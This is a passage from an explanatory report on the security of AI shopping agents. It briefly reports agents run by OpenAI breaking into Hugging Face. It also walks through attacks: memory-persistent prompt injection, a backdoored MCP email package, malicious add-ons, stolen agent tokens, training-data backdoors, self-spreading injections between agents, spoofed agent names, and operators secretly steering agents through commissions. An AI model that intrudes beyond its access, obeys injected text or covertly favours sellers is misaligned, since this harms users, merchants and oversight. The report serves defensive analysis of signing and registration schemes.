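An injection normally ends with the session, when the program clears the model's input, but it lasts longer if it leads the agent to save something to memory. Reco lists stored memory, tool output and users' own messages as routes for injection. Suppose a web page leads the office manager's agent to save a note that a certain wholesaler is her firm's approved supplier. The surrounding program will add that note to the model's input on every later purchase. The operator could compare the agent's code with the approved copy every morning and find no difference. Including the memory in the comparison wouldn't help much, because an uncompromised agent's memory also changes with every purchase.

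Many agents get their tools from *tool servers*, programs that offer functions such as sending an email or looking up stock through a common format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server can inject instructions through the text it sends to the model. It also runs its own code, often with the agent's credentials, so it can do harm without fooling the model. The packages that programmers use to build the program around the model can also do harm this way. White (2025), the head of a security vendor, warned in the opinion piece *Autonomous Shopping Agents Bring Innovation* that somebody could slip malicious code into a well-meant open-source shopping agent.

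Three months later, the security company Koi reported a similar case. The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, although its author had no connection with the service. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, from September 2025, added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi estimated that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week. Operators whose software updated itself got the new line automatically, and recipients still saw the right message from the right sender.

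In early 2026, Koi examined ClawHub, a public store of add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found that 341 of its 2,857 add-ons (12%) were malicious. Nearly all of the malicious add-ons appeared to come from a single campaign. The 12% figure doesn't show how many users were affected, and most of the malicious add-ons may have had very few users.

### Credentials, training data and the host

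Many services let an agent log in with a *token*, a string of characters that works like a password and that its holder can use from anywhere. Businesses put Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, on their websites to talk to potential customers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen Drift's tokens and used them from August 8 to at least August 18 to copy data out of those businesses' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

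The attackers didn't have to deceive Drift's model, and Drift may have answered visitors normally throughout. Salesforce's API received requests with valid tokens from an application that its customers had approved. The attackers' use of the tokens gave them away, since a chat agent doesn't normally export a company's records in bulk. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20, which ended this access immediately. A poisoned memory or package is harder to disable because someone has to find it first.

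Poisoning training data gives an attacker the longest-lasting hold on an agent but the least control over when the attack takes effect. It can plant the kind of backdoor discussed earlier, with a trigger hidden in the model's weights. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models did not need more. An attacker can publish 250 web pages in an afternoon. But that backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and one that steers purchases towards a particular wholesaler would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an agent.

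An intruder with administrator access to the host machine can read the agent's keys, edit its instructions and memory, or change each order just before the program signs it. He can also falsify the evidence that Nguyen and Husain's checks rely on, because it comes from the agent's own host. They acknowledge that a compromised host could report the approved model and instructions while running others. A dishonest operator or hosting provider could do the same. If the operator rents its model, an intruder can also sit between the agent and the model and alter what passes between them, as White describes. This attack changes neither the agent's code nor the model.

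### From one agent to the next

Each agent in a negotiation has to read what the other sends, so a compromised agent can cause a sound one to act wrongly. Nguyen and Husain recorded a simple case in which one organisation's agent was instructed to have a student marked as graduated in another organisation's records. It passed the request along, and the second organisation's agent saved the change and confirmed it. The second agent's code was sound, and it altered the record only because a known partner asked it to.

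Without checks, the agents avoided the false entry in only 15% of trials of this attack. Verifying identities and checking that software was approved made no real difference. A rule in ordinary code that lets outside requests read records but never change them raised the figure to 71%. With a similar rule, the wholesaler's agent could quote prices to anyone, but only a separate program could change the price list.

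A message can spread further only if it makes the agent that receives it send it on. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built messages like this in 2024 and showed them spreading between AI email assistants in a test environment. Cross reports that OpenAI's own testers have since identified self-replicating attacks too. The agents don't have to use the same model. Zou reported in *Current State of AI Agent Security* in December 2025 that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

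Like an infectious disease, such a message dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. That average is the number of agents it contacts multiplied by the chance of compromising each one. At Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks, a compromised agent would have to try 15 attacks on each of about 44 others to compromise one more on average. With Nemotron, it would need just over one contact. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the attacks in the test had to produce only one harmful action and did not also have to copy themselves.

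Buyers' and sellers' agents differ a lot in how many contacts they have. The office manager's agent might talk to three wholesalers a month. If each message had a 0.2% chance of compromising its recipient, a wholesaler's agent that quotes prices to 500 buyers a day would compromise about one buyer a day until somebody noticed.

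## Agents run by or for a dishonest party

A *malicious* agent does harm while working as its controller intends. Nobody has injected text into it or tampered with its packages, so there is nothing to repair. A buyer may use one to spend from stolen cards, sometimes under the name of a well-known agent, and a seller may run one for a shop that does not exist. An operator or host may also alter what its own agent sends, or take money to make the agent favour certain sellers. Security companies have counted millions of false uses of agents' names, but the public evidence against operators consists of a few accusations on social media.

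### Stolen cards and borrowed names

A thief with a stolen card can use an ordinary agent. He can open an account with the app the office manager uses, add the card and ask for 40 chairs, delivered to a rented storage unit. The operator is honest, the agent does as its user asks, and the wholesaler receives an ordinary order. When the real cardholder notices, her bank reverses the payment (a chargeback). According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the merchant ultimately bears that loss unless it can show that the payment was properly authorised. The analysis adds that nobody has settled how a merchant can show this when an agent started the payment.

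The thief can also break into an account that already has somebody's card on file. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent in one week of October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, and presumably chose the name because many sites let known agents in.

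A program that visits a website sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the software. Any program can send any string, so impersonating another program takes no skill. Sites used to limit the damage by letting well-behaved bots read pages but not submit anything. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* describes research by the security company Radware, which points out that sites must now let agents submit forms and pay, so an attacker using an agent's name can do so too.

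Measured rates of impersonation range from under 1% to well over half. HUMAN Security examined two weeks of traffic under the names of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages, and judged 5.7% of it false. In DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate for February, nearly 2.4%, and Meta's had the most false requests, 16.4 million. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), an academic paper, reports figures from one institution, where 33 of 9,103 visits under the name of Google's crawler (0.4%) and 381 of 15,132 under the name of Baidu's (2.5%) were probably false. The institution's own filters had probably removed many impostors before the researchers counted. The researchers also used a rough method. If 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated visits from any other network as suspect, which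 misses impostors who rent machines on the same network as the real bot.

The security company Cequence has found much higher shares. In the week of the sign-in attempts, it also counted genuine visits by agents in five industries, and the false visits to that one marketplace outnumbered all of them by roughly three to two. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that Cequence also found that 63% of visits under the names of Perplexity's agents were attempts to find keys, configuration files and administrators' pages.

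These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Crawlers make billions of requests, so even millions of impostor requests are a small share, while a single campaign can account for most of the visits under one name at one site. The wholesaler therefore can't take 2% or 5.7% as the chance that its next agent order comes from an impostor. The counts also cover website visits, most of which never reach a checkout. Apart from the academic counts, they come from companies that sell bot protection.

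Many sites don't check the name an agent gives. DataDome sent requests under false agent names to roughly 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most served the page as usual. A shop loses little by showing its public catalogue to an impostor. The test didn't go as far as the checkout, where the same result would be more alarming.

A missing name is no sign of dishonesty either. When DataDome asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to fetch one page, the site received 16 requests from 12 addresses. None named Grok, and they looked like visits from ordinary browsers. In a case that Help Net Security describes, a newly launched personal agent was signing in to a telecom carrier's site and adding phones to carts while presenting itself as a desktop browser. A browser update exposed it, because the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the agent's traffic went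 from almost none on that version to about 98% within 48 hours. The change was so fast because one company was updating all the agent's browsers at once.

### What a fraud system loses at checkout

Fraud systems give each order a risk score, and much of that score is based on evidence that a particular person is at a particular device. In the interview *Fraud in the age of agentic* (Ionescu, 2025), Jeff Otto of Riskified says this evidence disappears when an agent makes the purchase.

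For example, shops tend to trust network addresses from home internet connections and distrust those from data centres, where bots usually run. Meta's Muse works from a computer in the cloud, and 99.3% of its requests in one DataDome sample came from cloud infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). An honest customer who uses Muse therefore arrives from the sort of address a bot would use, and the shop doesn't see the customer's own laptop, which it may have recognised for years.

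A shop has even less information about an order placed through an API. Many shops run a small script in the visitor's browser that records details of the device and the visitor's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) points out that a request sent straight to an API may never run that script. It adds that a single request may not reveal its purpose, since an authorised assistant checking an order can at first look like a bot trying to get into the account.

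Riskified found 34% of the data missing in its ChatGPT test, but that figure doesn't measure how much worse its models became, because some inputs matter far more than others. Losing the device's history could matter more than losing ten minor fields. The operator could also make up for part of the loss if it is willing to share how long the account has existed and what it has bought.

A fraud-detection system with less data will refuse more honest orders or accept more fraudulent ones. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 agent orders are fraudulent and the system catches 8 of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the 990 honest orders, it refuses about 20. If missing data raises that error rate to 10%, it refuses 99 honest orders and still catches only 8 fraudulent ones. With an error rate that high, a shop might prefer to block agents altogether while they bring in so few sales.

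Otto also reports that traffic from AI chatbots was 2.3 times as risky as traffic from Google search at a large ticket seller, and 1.8 times as risky at an electronics shop. This referred traffic includes people who clicked a link in a chatbot's answer and then made the purchase themselves. The figures also come from just two of Riskified's clients, so they are weak evidence about agents that buy.

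Watching behaviour over time can replace some of the lost signals. At one consumer brand, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had looked too harmless for conventional bot detection to stop. But a single order for 40 chairs doesn't produce a pattern like a flood of failed logins.

### Two figures from Visa

Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (November 2025) reports a 450% rise in dark-web posts about AI agents and a 25% rise in malicious transactions by bots. Articles on this subject often repeat both figures.

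For the first figure, Visa's risk team counted six months of posts in underground online communities that mentioned "AI Agent", and found over 450% more than in the previous six months. Visa gives no starting number with the figure, so the rise could be from 20 posts to 110 or from 20,000 to 110,000. Someone who mentions AI agents may be advertising a tool, asking a question or complaining about the hype. Mentions of AI agents also rose steeply in lawful places in 2025, and Visa doesn't compare the two increases. The figure shows that criminals are talking about agents more, as one would expect, but it doesn't measure crime.

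The 25% figure, which is closer to actual fraud, is the six-month rise in malicious transactions started by bots. In the United States, the rise was 40%. But a bot can be any automated program, including a simple script that tries stolen card numbers, and criminals had such scripts long before language models. Visa forecasts that bot activity of this kind will grow as agents do more shopping. Vorniceanu (2026), presenting the views of the payments consultant Chris Jones, cites both figures and concludes that the threat has become "measurable". Bot fraud is measurable, but neither figure isolates fraud by or against AI shopping agents.

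### Shops that do not exist

Vorniceanu describes the best-documented case of a fake seller in an AI recommendation. Ask Silver, a British scam-detection service, asked ChatGPT to recommend popular bags from Russell and Bromley, a British shoe and accessories retailer. ChatGPT answered with products and prices, but several of the sites it cited were fraudulent copies of the retailer's site. Shoppers who followed such links lost money and exposed their payment details.

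Russell and Bromley was an unusually easy target. It went into administration in January 2026 and became part of the retailer Next, leaving no official Russell and Bromley site to compare the copies with. One question about one such brand can't show how often this happens, and in this case people made the purchases themselves after ChatGPT directed them to the sites. The fraudsters only needed to get their pages into the material that ChatGPT searches, which didn't require breaking into OpenAI's systems. The security company Huntress reported in March 2026 that scammers were publishing pages designed for AI tools to cite.

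If an agent could also pay, no person would look at the shop before the money was sent. In a scenario Visa describes, a counterfeit shop passes automated checks, offers prices far below the market, takes the agent's order and then reuses the stored card details elsewhere. A single-use card number, like the one in the chair purchase, would prevent the reuse but would not recover the $5,920 if the chairs never arrived.

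Jones argues that agents make this fraud easier because a person notices an odd web address or an unfamiliar name, and an agent has no such instinct. He is probably right about some current agents, but people often fall for fake shops too, and an agent could check the age of a web address and the seller's company registration before every purchase, which almost no human shopper does. Jones makes a stronger point when he complains that the payment industry has built several systems to show sellers that a buyer's agent is genuine, but very little to show agents that a seller is genuine. The closest thing he finds is Visa's Agentic Directory, a list of merchants that Visa has verified.

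Fake sellers also use agents. Visa found a network of fraudulent websites that each had a conversational AI agent. The agents made the sites look more legitimate and kept victims occupied for days or weeks with fake customer support so that they would not call their banks. This is a particular problem for a buyer's agent, which would normally start a dispute over missing chairs by messaging the seller's agent.

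### Operators and hosts that alter their own agent

The party that runs an agent can put words in its mouth. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, set out what a dishonest host can do: replace the model, change what goes into it, invent or suppress its answers, or choose which answers to release. (An AI company that rents out a model can also quietly serve a cheaper one.)

Choosing which answers to release is the least obvious of these. Suppose the wholesaler's operator runs its selling agent twenty times on the same request from the office manager's agent, gets quotes from $139 to $158 a chair, and sends the $158 quote. The model produced that quote from the approved instructions, and the operator altered nothing. A buyer who could verify the quote would find it genuine and still be paying the highest of the twenty prices.

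The reported cases of operators interfering with their agents all come from cryptocurrency. Grigor and colleagues cite one in which developers impersonated their own agent for financial gain, and others in which developers allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise crypto tokens or approve salary payments. If people buy a token because they believe an independent AI picked it, a developer who writes the AI's messages by hand can move the price. The sources are posts on X from 2024, one of them presented as evidence from an agent's message logs, so these are accusations by members of the public that no court has confirmed.

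Operators' opportunity to misuse their control over agents is much better documented than actual cases of misuse. Grigor and colleagues compared seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and found none on which an agent's conduct was independent of its host. On four of them, the operator controls what the agent does. For an ordinary shopping agent, this is unobjectionable, because nobody claims that it acts independently of the company behind it. But the office manager and the wholesaler both assume that the messages she reads are her agent's work.

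### Agents with divided loyalties

An operator can profit from an agent without stealing anything. Suppose the wholesaler pays the operator of the office manager's app a 5% commission, and a rival that pays no commission sells the same chairs for $5,700. If the agent leaves the rival off its shortlist, the operator earns $296 on the $5,920 order, the office manager's employer overpays by $220, and the purchase is still under her $6,000 limit.

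Six banks from several countries, including NatWest, ING and Bank of America, raised this problem, among other topics, in their September 2026 paper *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their central concern: "Consumers are unclear if AI agents will act in their interests." According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), the banks say an agent's ranking of products and payment methods might be swayed by a higher commission or by a lower cost in tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Even if nobody bribes it, an operator that pays by the token saves money when its agent compares three wholesalers instead of thirty.

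The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that the banks also warn that agents may enter customers' card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks have a financial interest in which payment methods agents use, because they issue cards and lose business when agents pay some other way. They want providers to disclose whom an agent acts for and how it decides, including which options are sponsored. Their principles are voluntary and have no timetable for adoption. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* notes that the banks plan a further paper on how to put the principles into practice.

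Experiments suggest that steering would be easy to do and hard to notice. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot, some versions of which included targeted advertisements in their answers. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and gave higher ratings to answers that contained unlabelled ones. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called the practice manipulative.

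For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly changed each product's position, price, ratings and labels to see how these affected AI agents' choices. All the models favoured products in the top row. A "sponsored" label made them less likely to choose a product, and an endorsement from the platform made them more likely to. An operator could therefore steer its agent by reordering search results before the model sees them, without writing an incriminating instruction that someone could find. It would also have a reason to leave off the "sponsored" label. The experiment varied the shop's pages rather than an operator's program, so it is evidence that such steering would work, but not that any operator does it.

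A single purchase can't show whether an agent secretly favors a seller. Muse's all-Skechers shortlist in the Reuters test was more likely the result of a poor search than of a secret deal, but it would have looked the same either way. Someone could detect the bias by running the same request hundreds of times, with and without the paying seller, but the office manager buys chairs only once every few years and wouldn't have enough results to compare.

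### One message with several possible causes

Suppose the wholesaler receives a last-minute message with the order: "Please deliver to Unit 9, Harbour Road." The office may have moved, a prompt injection on a web page may have changed the address, a thief may be using a stolen card through an honest app, or the operator may be stealing the chairs. The message can be identical in all four cases.

More careful reading won't help the wholesaler, and a little probability explains why. For someone who suspects either a malicious agent or a compromised one, Bayes' rule gives

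*odds after the message = odds before × P(message | malicious) / P(message | compromised)*.

If both kinds of agent are equally likely to send this message, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The fraction may differ a little from 1, since a thief may prefer certain goods or addresses. To learn much more, the wholesaler needs other evidence, such as the operator's logs, the experience of other sellers or a phone call to the office.

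The wholesaler's response should depend on whether an outsider hijacked the agent or the operator is the thief. If an outsider hijacked it, the wholesaler should tell the operator, which can delete the poisoned note or remove the bad package and restart the agent. If the operator is the thief, contacting it would tip it off, and any logs it supplies may be false. The wholesaler should then stop accepting its orders and go to the payment company. Treating a hijacking as theft by the operator also harms innocent people, because a ban on the operator shuts out the office manager and all its other honest customers.

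Blame also depends on the cause, and the law is unsettled. US law limits what consumers owe for unauthorised electronic payments, but the Consumer Bankers Association warns that the limit may not apply when a consumer has given an agent the card, so the consumer could have to pay for the agent's mistakes. The limit does not cover the office manager's employer, because it is a business. According to InfoCom, the six banks want liability to depend on where the risk or error entered the transaction, which is fair but requires somebody to identify that point. The banks also complain that current dispute procedures leave out some of the parties involved. The operator, which holds the logs, may well be one of them.

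A dishonest operator will probably claim that someone hijacked its agent. It can create evidence for this by planting a prompt injection on a web page and sending its own agent to read the page. The logs would then record a real attack, and an investigator would have to find out who planted the injection.

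## Signed identity: proving who vouches for an agent

The wholesaler can't tell from a suspicious delivery address whether the office has moved or somebody is stealing the chairs, but it can at least find out which operator the order came from. User-agent strings are easily faked, so Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. The operator signs its agent's web requests with a secret key, and the seller checks the signatures with a public key that the operator has published. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the rules in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

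### One signed order

The operator first creates a pair of keys, keeping the secret key on its servers and publishing the public key at a fixed address on its website. It doesn't need to contact the wholesaler in advance.

When the agent sends the order for 40 chairs, the program around the model adds three lines to the request. They contain the web address of the operator's keys, a list of what the signature covers, and the signature. The wholesaler's server then makes its check:

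1. It reads the address and downloads the operator's public keys, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches the one in the request.
3. It checks that the signature has not expired. If the shop insists on single-use numbers, it also checks that this number is new.
4. It rebuilds the exact text that the operator should have signed, using the request it received, and tests the signature against that text and the public key.

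Many shops leave this work to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that handles traffic before it reaches the shop.

An attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature but may still try to reuse or alter a genuine request. The signed fields limit what the attacker can do with that request.

| Signed field | In the chair order | What it stops | Does the IETF draft require it? |
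|---|---|---|---|
| Site | The wholesaler's web address | Reuse at another shop | Yes |
| Address of the keys | A page on the operator's site | Passing the request off as another operator's | Yes |
| Key fingerprint | A short code for one public key | Use of a key the operator has not published | Yes |
| Start and expiry times | 10:00 and 10:05 | Reuse after 10:05 | Yes |
| Tag | A label for the signature's purpose | Use of a signature made for something else | Yes |
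| Method and page | "Submit", to the order page | Turning a catalogue visit into an order | No |
| Hash of the contents | The fingerprint of the order itself | Changing 40 chairs to 400 | No |
| Single-use number (nonce) | A long random number | A second use before 10:05 | No |

A dishonest shop receives genuine signed requests from every agent that visits it. Without the site field, the shop could forward a request from the office manager's agent to the wholesaler and pose as that agent.

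The optional fields matter more for purchases than for ordinary browsing. If the operator signs only the required ones, anyone who copies a request can reuse its signature, until it expires, with any page and any contents on the same site. Encryption normally keeps strangers from copying requests in transit, but someone with access to the shop's logs might be able to copy them. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch a page. The operator should include it for an order worth $5,920.

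One recommendation is that signatures expire within 24 hours, but an attacker could still copy a signed order and resend it before then. The shop can prevent this by requiring a single-use number in each signed order and rejecting any number it has already seen. It only needs to store each number until the signature expires. If the shop runs several servers, they have to share one list of used numbers. Otherwise an attacker could send the copy to a server that hasn't seen the original.

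A server can also accept a forgery with a mathematically valid signature if it checks requests against every key it has ever stored. The attacker publishes a key on his own site and visits the shop once so that its server stores the key. He then signs a new request with that key but gives a well-known operator's address. The server finds his key, confirms the signature and attributes the request to the operator. The operator can't notice this, because the server never contacts the operator's site. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to accept a key only for the address that published it.

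Sometimes the server can't complete the check, for example because the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major advise shops to record such a request as unverified rather than invalid, so that a brief outage doesn't make an honest operator look like a forger.

### Registration with Visa and Mastercard

Anyone with a website, including a card thief, can publish a key. Web Bot Auth alone can show the wholesaler that the same party has come back, but not whether that party is honest. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay add a register of approved agents. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that each card company keeps a directory of its registered agents' keys. A signature that matches a key in Mastercard's directory shows that Mastercard admitted the agent that the key belongs to.

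Both systems also require the single-use number. Visa gives agents one tag for browsing and another for paying, so a shop can let an agent browse without accepting orders from it. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, uses one tag for both. It tells merchants to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes, but its sample request is valid for an hour and would fail that check.

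To register with Visa, an operator must join the company's programme for agent purchases, meet security and compliance requirements, and complete the related certifications. It must also set up Visa's systems for substitute card numbers and for passkeys, which let customers approve payments with a fingerprint or face scan. Visa calls its vetting "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. According to VentureBeat, each approved agent then gets its own signing key.

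Mastercard lists four requirements for certification by the card networks. The agent must confirm who the customer is and get explicit permission before buying. It must pay with substitute card numbers and never handle the real one. It must record accurately what the customer asked for, including quantities and limits, and it must follow privacy rules. These requirements are sensible, and some concern the agent's behaviour as well as its owner's identity. But an operator can change the model or the instructions after the agent is certified, and its signing key will still work.

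Mastercard tells merchants to treat a valid signature as grounds for "high trust" and full access. It also advises them to skip the usual 3-D Secure challenge, in which the cardholder's bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment, because an agent normally can't complete it. The merchant then depends on the agent's provider to have checked the cardholder. Mastercard also tells merchants to keep their other fraud checks running, which is good advice because the signature contains no evidence about the cardholder.

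Customers who run their own agents, using free software such as OpenClaw, won't have these credentials. Mastercard advises merchants not to block them for that reason alone.

### How far the standards have got

Web Bot Auth uses the signature format HTTP Message Signatures, which is a published IETF standard, but Web Bot Auth itself is officially a work in progress. In September 2026, Meunier and Major released the first version adopted by the IETF's working group. That version expires on March 5, 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

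The card companies built on earlier versions, so a shop that strictly followed the September draft could turn away agents that Visa and Mastercard have approved. The draft requires the operator to sign the address of its keys, which Mastercard's sample request leaves unsigned. It also prescribes a single tag, "web-bot-auth", and lets servers discard signatures with any other tag. The companies can presumably resolve these differences, but for now an operator that wants its agent accepted everywhere has to support several variants.

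Some large services already sign their requests. ChatGPT's agent mode does so with the general tag and keys published at chatgpt.com, and Mastercard reports live purchases by certified agents in Thailand and Latin America. Signing is much rarer among the tool servers that agents use. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 of them in April and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replays. Sharif is promoting a framework to fill that gap, which could bias the survey, but a modest bias wouldn't change the conclusion that signing is rare among these servers.

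### Signed Agent Cards

The buyer's agent also needs to verify whom it is dealing with. If the wholesaler's agent uses the A2A protocol, the buyer's agent gets the address for orders from the wholesaler's Agent Card. An attacker can copy a trusted wholesaler's card and change only the address, so that buyers' orders go to the attacker. Ghumare calls this *shadowing* and describes a related attack in which the card's descriptions contain a prompt injection.

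A2A version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card:

1. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It signs that text with its secret key and attaches the signature to the card.
3. The buyer's agent puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

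If the attacker has changed the address, the check fails. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for users of an agent-building framework, explains that the signature still protects the card after someone saves it or passes it through a directory, while an encrypted connection protects it only during the download. Once a user turns checking on, the framework also rejects unsigned cards, because otherwise an attacker could remove the signature.

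The buyer's agent still has to get the public key from a source it trusts. A card can include a web address for its key, and a forger can put his own address there. The forged card will then pass the check with the forger's key.

Even if the key is the right one, the skills listed on the card are only the publisher's claims. If the wholesaler writes that its agent can confirm stock within a minute and arrange delivery in two days, the signature proves only that the wholesaler made that claim. A dishonest publisher can also sign a card that contains a prompt injection, and the signature will still be valid.

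### What a valid signature supports

A valid signature shows only that someone holding the key sent the fields the signature covers. If the shop doesn't check single-use numbers, even that conclusion is slightly too strong, because somebody else may have resent a copy of the message.

Visa goes further in *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, which says a valid signature establishes that a request comes from "a trustworthy source". Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to its sample code, adds that a merchant can verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. But Meunier and Major write that a signature provides no information about "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". The signature only connects the request to an agent that Visa vetted. Visa may well have good grounds to trust that agent, but they come from its vetting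 and any further evidence it receives, such as a record of the user's approval.

That connection breaks if somebody steals the key. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but an intruder on the operator's server may still be able to make the hardware sign their orders.

Even if the key is safe, the wholesaler doesn't know what the operator is running, because the key belongs to the operator and works equally well with a new model, a changed prompt or a poisoned memory. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that a model can give different answers to the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Sharif similarly objects that OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to an account, "authenticates the container" and not the software inside it that makes the decisions.

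The signature also does not identify the principal. The office manager and a man with a stolen card can use the same app, and the operator will sign both orders with the same key. The wholesaler needs separate evidence, such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, to learn whether the office manager approved this order.

More signatures don't necessarily help. Some agents use a browser run by another company, and the agent and the browser can each sign the request. The browser's signature can show that it forwarded a request with the agent's signature attached, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

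### How much a credential lowers the risk

A credential tells the wholesaler something about an agent's honesty only if malicious agents find it harder to get than honest ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of agents are malicious, and that 99% of honest agents and 90% of malicious agents can obtain the credential. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent with the credential is malicious:

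*0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.018*.

The risk falls from 2% to about 1.8%, which would hardly change anyone's decision. Even an unbreakable signature would give the same result, because the weakness is in the registration.

Now suppose the registrar checks company records, interviews the owners and tests the agent. Only 10% of malicious agents pass, but 20% of honest ones fail or don't apply. The table shows both cases for 10,000 agents, of which 200 are malicious.

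| | Easy registration | Strict registration |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents with the credential | 180 | 20 |
| Honest agents with the credential | 9,702 | 7,840 |
| Chance that an agent with the credential is malicious | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Honest agents without the credential | 98 | 1,960 |
| Chance that an agent without the credential is malicious | 17% | 8% |

Strict registration cuts the risk to an eighth. But a shop that accepted only registered agents would turn away 1,960 honest ones to keep out 180 malicious ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a bad order costs compared with a lost sale.

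A missing credential is much weaker evidence of malice when few agents have one. If only 5% of honest agents and 1% of malicious agents were registered, the chance that an unregistered agent was malicious would be 2.1%, almost the same as for agents overall. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. That is nearly right while signing is rare, but will become less true as more honest operators sign.

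These figures cover only agents that were malicious when they applied. Suppose outsiders have since compromised 1% of the honest registered agents. Under strict registration, that adds about 78 compromised agents to the 20 malicious ones and raises the chance that a registered agent is malicious or compromised to 1.25%. Even if the registrar never admitted a malicious agent, the wholesaler would still face a 1% risk. Past a certain point, stricter checks at registration reduce the risk less than finding compromised agents quickly.

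### Whether a reputable operator is enough

A wholesaler might reply that none of this matters if the operator is a large, well-known company. People treat most services this way. Few bank customers, for example, ask to see the bank's code. A company with a reputation to lose has reason to test its agents and keep good logs. It can also cover losses from its mistakes, and it is much less likely than an unknown website to be a front for card thieves.

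This is mostly evidence about the operator's intentions, but an agent can do serious harm that its operator never intended. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. A merchant ranking operators by reputation would surely have put OpenAI near the top. Salesloft was also an established company, and thieves used its Drift agent's tokens for at least ten days.

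An app's good reputation also attracts thieves. A popular app has many users, and some will pay with stolen cards. If shops check its orders less closely, thieves have a reason to choose it over an obscure one.

The operator's reputation therefore gives the wholesaler good reason to expect a response if something goes wrong, and perhaps compensation, but less reason to expect the agent to behave properly. That may be enough for an order of 40 chairs. If the damage could be more than the operator would or could pay, the wholesaler also needs evidence about the agent.

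### Blocking, revocation and responsibility

A name proves little about conduct, but it lets the wholesaler respond to bad conduct by blocking a single operator. Blocking a range of network addresses instead can shut out honest customers, because agents from many companies share the same cloud providers. Signatures also help against impostors like those that used a well-known agent's name at an online marketplace. If the real operator has promised to sign every request, the marketplace can reject unsigned requests made under that name without losing the real agent's customers.

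A blocked operator can set up a new web address and start again, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their system is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents. Registration with a card company makes a fresh start harder, because the operator has to pass the vetting again under another name.

Withdrawing a key takes time because Web Bot Auth has no message that cancels it at once. The operator removes the key from its website, and each shop stops accepting it when the shop's stored copy expires. In the draft's example, shops may keep a copy for a day, during which a thief can keep signing orders. A card company can presumably also refuse the agent's payments. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes how Mastercard gives registered agents special payment tokens that make each of their transactions traceable.

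Signatures also give the wholesaler someone to hold responsible. Only the operator should have the secret key, so its signature on a disputed order is evidence that the wholesaler can show to a payment company or a court. A shared password wouldn't provide this evidence, because either of them could have written the order. The signature has to cover the order's contents, though. If it covers only the site and the page, it proves that the operator's key signed a request to the order page, but not that the request was for 40 chairs.

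The operator also needs a separate identity for each of its agents. According to a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. When several agents share a key, the wholesaler may be able to use the signature or login to trace an order to the right company, but the company may not be able to tell which agent placed it.

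### The privacy cost of naming principals

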